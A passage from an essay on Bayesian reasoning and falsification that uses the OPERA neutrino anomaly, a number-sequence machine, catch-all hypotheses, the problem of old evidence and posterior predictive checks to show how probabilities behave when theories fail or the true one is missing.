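In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are very light particles that can pass through the Earth almost unhindered. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produced them in pulses, and a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 kilometres away, recorded some of them. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, so they were about 25 parts in a million faster.

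The estimated error was 6.9 nanoseconds from random variation and 7.4 from systematic causes, such as imperfectly known delays in cables and electronics. Together these give a standard deviation of about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations from zero. If the errors followed a normal curve of that width, an arrival that early would occur by chance about once in a billion experiments.

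Relativity predicted that the neutrinos would travel slower than light, but by far too little for the experiment to detect. Anyone who conditionalized on "the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds early" would therefore have given relativity a probability of zero. Hardly any physicists did this. In CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, declined to interpret the result physically and asked for independent measurements.

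Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, recalls that physicists put the odds against OPERA's result at about 10,000 to 1. Experience alone suggested about 1,000 to 1, because roughly one in a thousand truly shocking results survives further scrutiny, but Amelino-Camelia regards this as only a small part of physicists' confidence. One of the main reasons for the rest was other evidence about neutrinos. In 1987, detectors caught neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away. If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by the same fraction as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. The 1987 neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both results could be right only if the excess speed depended sharply on energy.

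Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, added that neutrinos travelling so fast would have lost energy on the way by emitting electron-positron pairs, so few high-energy neutrinos would have reached Italy. They concluded that this refuted the faster-than-light interpretation. Amelino-Camelia considers such arguments persuasive but not conclusive, because they rely on a particular way of modifying relativity.

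Relativity could remain overwhelmingly probable after a six-sigma result against it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds are a million to one that neutrinos do not outrun light, and the alternative is that they do so by exactly the reported amount. If normally distributed errors were the only other possible explanation, a miss of six standard deviations would divide the odds by e¹⁸, or about 66 million, leaving odds of 66 to 1 against relativity. Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that an unnoticed fault in the timing system would produce an early arrival of about this size. The report is then only about 100 times as probable if neutrinos outrun light as if they do not, and the odds on relativity fall to 10,000 to one.

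Particle physicists usually require five standard deviations before they claim a discovery. One reason, which Lyons (2013) calls the "subconscious Bayes factor" in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, is that even physicists who don't use Bayesian methods want stronger evidence for less plausible claims. Lyons suggests requiring more than eight standard deviations for faster-than-light neutrinos, but only three for a process that established theory predicts.

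A higher threshold would not reliably have caught the mistake, which was about ten times as large as the estimated systematic error. With more data and equally optimistic estimates of the systematic error, the same mistake could also have produced a result above a threshold of eight standard deviations. Lyons therefore thinks it is far better to allow for uncertainty about systematic errors directly than to raise the threshold for every experiment.

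The OPERA physicists first checked their statistical method. The original pulses lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, so nobody could tell when a given neutrino had set out. In the autumn of 2011 CERN sent pulses of only 3 nanoseconds, and the 20 neutrinos that OPERA recorded still seemed to arrive early. The effect was reproducible, as Popper required, but the second run used the same clock and cables as the first, so any fault in them would have affected both runs.

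That winter the team found two faults. A badly connected optical cable was delaying the signal that synchronized the detector's clock by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem early. The clock also ran slightly fast, which made them seem late and partly offset the cable's effect. Muons from cosmic rays provided an independent check. Some crossed both OPERA and LVD, a neighbouring detector about 160 metres away, and the difference between the two recorded times had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. All the original neutrino data came from between those dates. After correcting for both faults, Adam and colleagues measured an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds, which is smaller than the measurement error.

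Further early arrivals could still have lowered the odds for relativity, even though they started at a million to one. If each experiment had an independent 1 percent chance of a fault that imitated the effect, a second early arrival would have cut the odds from 10,000 to 1 to 100 to 1, and a third would have made them even. For someone with a prior of exactly 1 for relativity, no number of early arrivals could have lowered that probability. In fact, the neighbouring ICARUS experiment, which had its own timing system, reported in March 2012 that seven neutrinos had travelled at a speed consistent with that of light. By June, according to CERN, all four experiments at Gran Sasso agreed with that result.

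## What if every hypothesis is refuted, or the true one was never listed?

A record that contradicts every hypothesis on a list may be a mistake, as OPERA's was. If checks find no error in the record, the list must be incomplete. Suppose the machine with four possible rules again displays 2, 4 and 8 for the first three inputs. Rules A and B have failed, C has a probability of 2/3, and D has a probability of 1/3. The user then enters 4 several times. C predicts 16 and D predicts 14, but the machine displays 15 every time.

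Conditionalization now sets C and D to zero, which leaves nothing to rescale, and Bayes' theorem runs into the same problem:

P(C | 15) = P(15 | C) × P(C) / P(15) = (0 × 2/3) / 0 = 0/0.

Multiplying both sides by P(15) gives P(C | 15) × 0 = 0, which is true whatever P(C | 15) is, so the laws of probability don't determine its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the problem by stating conditionalization only for evidence that is true in at least some of the possibilities under consideration. *A categorical foundation for Bayesian probability* (2012) makes a similar restriction, on the grounds that nobody should expect a meaningful inference from a model that makes the data impossible.

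Modus tollens still refutes all four rules, because each implies an output other than 15. It also refutes the assumption that the machine follows one of them. But the user's probabilities don't indicate which other rule to try, because the user gave 15 a probability of zero whether C was true or false. Assigning zero in both cases violates Alamino's second condition for a falsifying experiment.

Allowing a tiny chance of display errors and letting it shrink to zero replaces 0/0 with a limit, but that limit depends on the noise model. If all wrong numbers are equally probable, the posteriors approach 2/3 for C and 1/3 for D, since explaining the outputs takes one error under C or D, two under A and three under B. If the display is instead twice as likely to show a number one too high as one too low, the posteriors for C and D both approach 1/2. In both cases, the user ends up almost certain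 that the machine follows C or D.

### When the last survivor gets a probability of one

In the original run, the fourth output was 14 and D, as the only rule left on the list, ended with a probability of 1. Infinitely many unlisted rules produce the same outputs, including

n² − n + 2 + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

for every whole number k. The added term is zero for the first four inputs. For n = 5, D predicts 22 and the rule with k = 1 predicts 46. The user is certain of 22 only because the list left out every rule that predicts something else.

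Duhem asked whether two hypotheses in physics ever form as strict a dilemma as two contradictory theorems in geometry (quoted in Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015, *New theory about old evidence*). His example was light, which might be neither particles nor waves, so refuting one theory would not prove the other.

When the hypotheses are probabilistic, a false one can approach a probability of 1 without producing 0/0. Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and that the only hypotheses listed, with equal priors, are that it is fair and that it lands heads 90 percent of the time. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds on the fair coin are more than 10¹²⁶ to 1, although the coin is not fair. More generally, as Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, if the truth is not on the list, the posterior tends to concentrate on the listed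 hypotheses closest to it, as measured by likelihood. Even those may be too far from the truth for the purpose at hand.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The user can avoid 0/0 by adding a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Suppose the user gives it a prior of 0.1 and reduces the other priors by a tenth, so that D starts at 0.09. If the fourth output is 15, the catch-all's probability rises to 1, as long as it gave the four outputs a positive probability. The user then learns only that the machine follows some other rule, which doesn't help predict the fifth output.

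The catch-all also matters if the fourth output is 14. Let x be the probability that it gives to the outputs 2, 4, 8 and 14. The posterior of D is then

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1x),

which is 0.999 if x is 0.001, but 0.90 if x is 0.1. To calculate x, the user would have to average over all the unlisted rules, weighted by how plausible each one is. Nobody can do that for rules nobody has thought of. Even so, x cannot exceed 1, so the posterior of D must be at least 0.47. A deterministic hypothesis that has predicted everything correctly always has a guaranteed minimum of this kind, which depends only on its prior and the total prior of its surviving rivals, including the catch-all.

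Statisticians have disagreed about whether this difficulty matters. George Barnard, in a discussion reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), insisted that hypotheses are useful only if they let us compute probabilities for the data, which requires them to be very well defined. Dennis Lindley called this a red herring. He held that a posterior only compares the hypotheses people have suggested, and that if someone thinks of a new one, "of course we bring it in". On that view, D's posterior of 1 is harmless as long as the user remembers that it is conditional on the list.

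A catch-all cannot always be ignored, even if its prior is very small, as Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. They imagine an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents. Theory A, with a prior of about 1/2, implies that one ball is labelled "Z" and all the others are labelled "A". Theories B to Y are similar, with ever smaller priors. Theory Z, with a prior of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, implies that all the balls are labelled "Z".

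Someone draws a "Z" ball. If we leave out theory Z because it was so improbable, theory A keeps its probability of about 1/2, since theories A to Y all made the draw equally surprising. If we include Z, it becomes almost certain and A's probability falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. (The paper prints 3 × 10⁻⁷, but its inputs give the smaller number.) Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can safely ignore the unlisted theories only if we are certain that none of them explains the data, or if at least one listed theory makes the data reasonably probable. The output 15 is the extreme case. Every listed rule gave it a probability of zero, so any positive prior on the catch-all would have determined the result.

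### Adding a new theory

Suppose the user now thinks of two rules that fit all four outputs. Rule F gives the maximum number of pieces you can get by cutting a cake with n flat cuts, which is (n³ + 5n + 6)/6. Rule G starts with 1, 2, 4, 8, and each later term is the sum of the previous four, so the next term is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. For n = 5, F predicts 26 and G predicts 29.

The philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all. The user might give F a prior of 0.02 and G a prior of 0.01, and leave 0.07 for rules still unknown, without changing the priors of the old rules. After the four outputs, F is twice as probable as G, and all the old rules have probability zero. The absolute probabilities of F and G still depend on how likely the outputs are under the remaining catch-all, which is unknown.

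Earman objected that this method gives a theory a low prior merely because someone thought of it late. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what it has left, the tenth gets a prior of only about 0.0001. He also doubted that the method could describe scientific revolutions, which introduce radically new theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer the first objection by leaving the catch-all's prior unspecified, so that nobody can calculate when it will run out.

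Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two versions of their method. The "vocal" version uses symbols without numerical values for the catch-all's prior and likelihood. The "silent" version leaves both out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. In both versions, adding a theory preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. They recommend the silent version for ordinary use and the vocal one when a new theory appears.

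The machine example requires the vocal version because the silent version makes room for a new rule by multiplying the old rules' current probabilities by a common factor, and after the output 15 those probabilities are 0/0. The user has to go back to the priors from before the first output, add F and G, and repeat the calculation. This gives 2/3 for F and 1/3 for G, supposing that one of them is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method yields only such conditional beliefs. It therefore doesn't determine how much the user should bet on 26. They also leave the decision to look for a new theory outside their model.

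### The problem of old evidence

The user thought of F because of the four outputs, so it seems that those outputs should support it. But the user has already conditionalized on them, which makes their probability 1. If F joins the list with a probability of P(F), then

P(F | outputs) = P(outputs | F) × P(F) / P(outputs) = 1 × P(F) / 1 = P(F).

The outputs do not change the probability of F. The philosopher Clark Glymour identified this problem, called the problem of old evidence, in 1980. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, who call it "one of the most troubling and persistent challenges" for Bayesian accounts of confirmation.

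Garber's remedy, which lets scientists learn that a theory implies the old data, doesn't help here. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that such remedies assume the theory already has a probability, and rule F had none until the user thought of it. They propose assigning the new theory a prior retroactively, as if the outputs were still unknown, and then counting the outputs as evidence.

They illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for Salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 percent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the first hypothesis and 0.00032 under the second, so if the two started out equally probable, the second is now about three million times as probable. Then the inspector wonders whether the test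 strips were contaminated, which would make every result positive. With equal retroactive priors, this hypothesis is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen on the same evidence.

However, it is hard to choose a prior as if you hadn't seen the data. The user looked for F among rules that fit, and for any four outputs, some polynomial of degree three or less would have fit. A cubic rule with no support beyond its fit should get a tiny prior. Rule F should get a larger one because it is also the solution to a simple question about cutting cakes, which someone could have asked before seeing the machine.

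If people can keep adding theories and give each one full credit for past data, they may never settle on the truth. Every time a theory fails, someone can propose another that fits all the data so far but is wrong about the next test, like the patched rivals of the raven law. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses a classical guarantee that the reasoner's probabilities will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The paper proposes a forward-looking method that preserves a version of this guarantee. For the machine, the obvious forward-looking test is to enter 5 and see whether it displays 26, 29 or something else.

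Hutter argues that Solomonoff's universal prior avoids the problem of old evidence, because it would give F and G prior probabilities before the first output, regardless of when somebody thought of them. But a person cannot use F's prior before thinking of F.

### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi think that Bayesians should stop trying to list every possibility. They distinguish the scientist from an imaginary "Bayesian agent", who has a fixed list of hypotheses and learns only by conditionalizing. For this agent, the truth must be "already partially believed before it can become known". In their view, adding a catch-all hypothesis can change the posteriors substantially, even if someone manages to work out its likelihood. They recommend that the scientist compare the fitted model directly with the data, without relying on Bayesian updating for this check.

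Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The scientist draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities, uses it to simulate a new data set of the same size, and repeats this many times. If the real data look unlike nearly all the simulations, something is wrong with the model. In the coin example, almost every simulation would come from the fair coin, which has less than a one in a billion chance of giving at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. The check therefore reveals a failure that can't be seen from the posterior probabilities alone. In the machine example, every simulation of the fourth output, using the probabilities from before it appeared, would be 14 or 16. Gelman and Shalizi say that one can simply apply modus tollens when data strictly violate a deterministic prediction in this way.

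Gelman's research on what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts provides an example. The researchers measured how strongly the districts favoured one party. Under the usual model, redrawing shifted this bias by the same amount in every state. A graph of the data showed that the model did not fit, before the researchers had a rival model to compare it with. They then allowed the effect to depend on the earlier bias, and found that redistricting mainly reduced bias, whichever party it had favoured.

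Other Bayesians object that anyone willing to consider a hypothesis outside the list should add it and update again. Gelman and Shalizi reply that no list could contain every distribution that might be correct. They add that physicists knew Newtonian physics was in serious trouble around 1900, before relativity or quantum mechanics existed to replace it. This agrees with Popper's early account, in which a theory can be falsified without a better rival. But a scientist cannot learn from a check how to correct the model, or how probable the corrected model is. The result also depends on which feature of the data the scientist compares. A scientist who checked only whether the coin's heads and tails seemed to alternate at random might find nothing wrong.

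Which hypothesis the scientist checks also matters. Gelman, in *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, criticizes researchers who refute a hypothesis they never believed and count this as support for their own. For instance, showing that the machine's outputs are not random would not test rule D.

### False theories that predict well

Suppose the true law is y = x² + 0.001x and someone proposes y = x². Exact data refute the proposal on the first test where x is not 0. At x = 1, the proposal predicts 1 and the true value is 1.001, so it is off by only 0.1 percent. At x = 10, it is off by 0.01 percent. Its posterior is still zero, because the Kronecker delta assigns a likelihood of zero to any mismatch, however small.

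Suppose the only rival to the refuted rule y = x² is a table that stores the correct values for x = 1 to 10 and, for any other x, spreads its probability evenly over a million possible values. The table should have a tiny prior because somebody constructed it after seeing the data, but any positive prior is enough to give it a posterior of 1. At x = 11 the true value is 121.011. The refuted rule predicts 121, while the table is almost useless. Alamino describes a similar trade-off in machine learning, where a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any data set perfectly but predicts new data poorly.

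Usefulness also depends on the purpose. At x = 0.001, y = x² gives only half the true value, so it would be a bad rule for someone who works with very small inputs. A posterior contains no information about which inputs matter to the user.

Measurement errors make the refutation gradual. If each reading has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 46,000 readings at x = 1 before the data typically favour the true law over y = x² by a factor of ten. But the posterior probability of y = x² still approaches zero as readings accumulate, even though its predictions are no less accurate than before. Gelman and Shalizi say that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them.

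Newtonian mechanics is the best-known theory of this kind. Its error for Mercury was 43 arcseconds per century. The planet travels about 540 million arcseconds around the Sun in that time, so the error was less than one part in ten million. Alamino notes that general relativity is unnecessary for most practical purposes, and less attractive because its calculations are harder. An engineer can use Newton's laws to design a bridge without giving them any probability of being exactly true.

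One can still give a high probability to a weaker claim about a false model. Gelman and Shalizi adopt the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion to test whether a model resembles reality closely enough, in the respects that matter, for reasoning based on it to be reliable, rather than whether it matches reality exactly. To use such a hypothesis in Bayes' theorem, one has to specify which quantity must be close to the truth, how close, and over what range. Let T be the claim that, for x between 0 and 10, the true value of y is always within 0.02 of x². The true law never differs from x² by more than 0.01 in this range, so it implies T. If the data make the true law nearly certain, they must make T nearly certain too, even though y = x² has probability zero.

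T can also gain support before anyone has thought of the true law. Suppose readings come in steps of 0.001 and T spreads its probability evenly over the 41 readings within its tolerance. Each reading within the tolerance then multiplies the odds on T by about 2,400 against a rival that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 100. T's even spread is an extra assumption, since the tolerance alone does not determine how probable each reading is.

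The physicist and philosopher Richard Dawid similarly proposes restricting the range of a theory's claim to an "empirical horizon", a limited domain of experiments, as *Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions* explains. For Newtonian mechanics, one such claim is that its formula for momentum is accurate to one part in a million for bodies moving at less than a thousandth of the speed of light, and relativity implies that this is true.

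A claim of approximate truth can still be refuted. If someone extended T to all positive values of x, a single exact reading at x = 21 would refute it, because the true value there differs from x² by 0.021.
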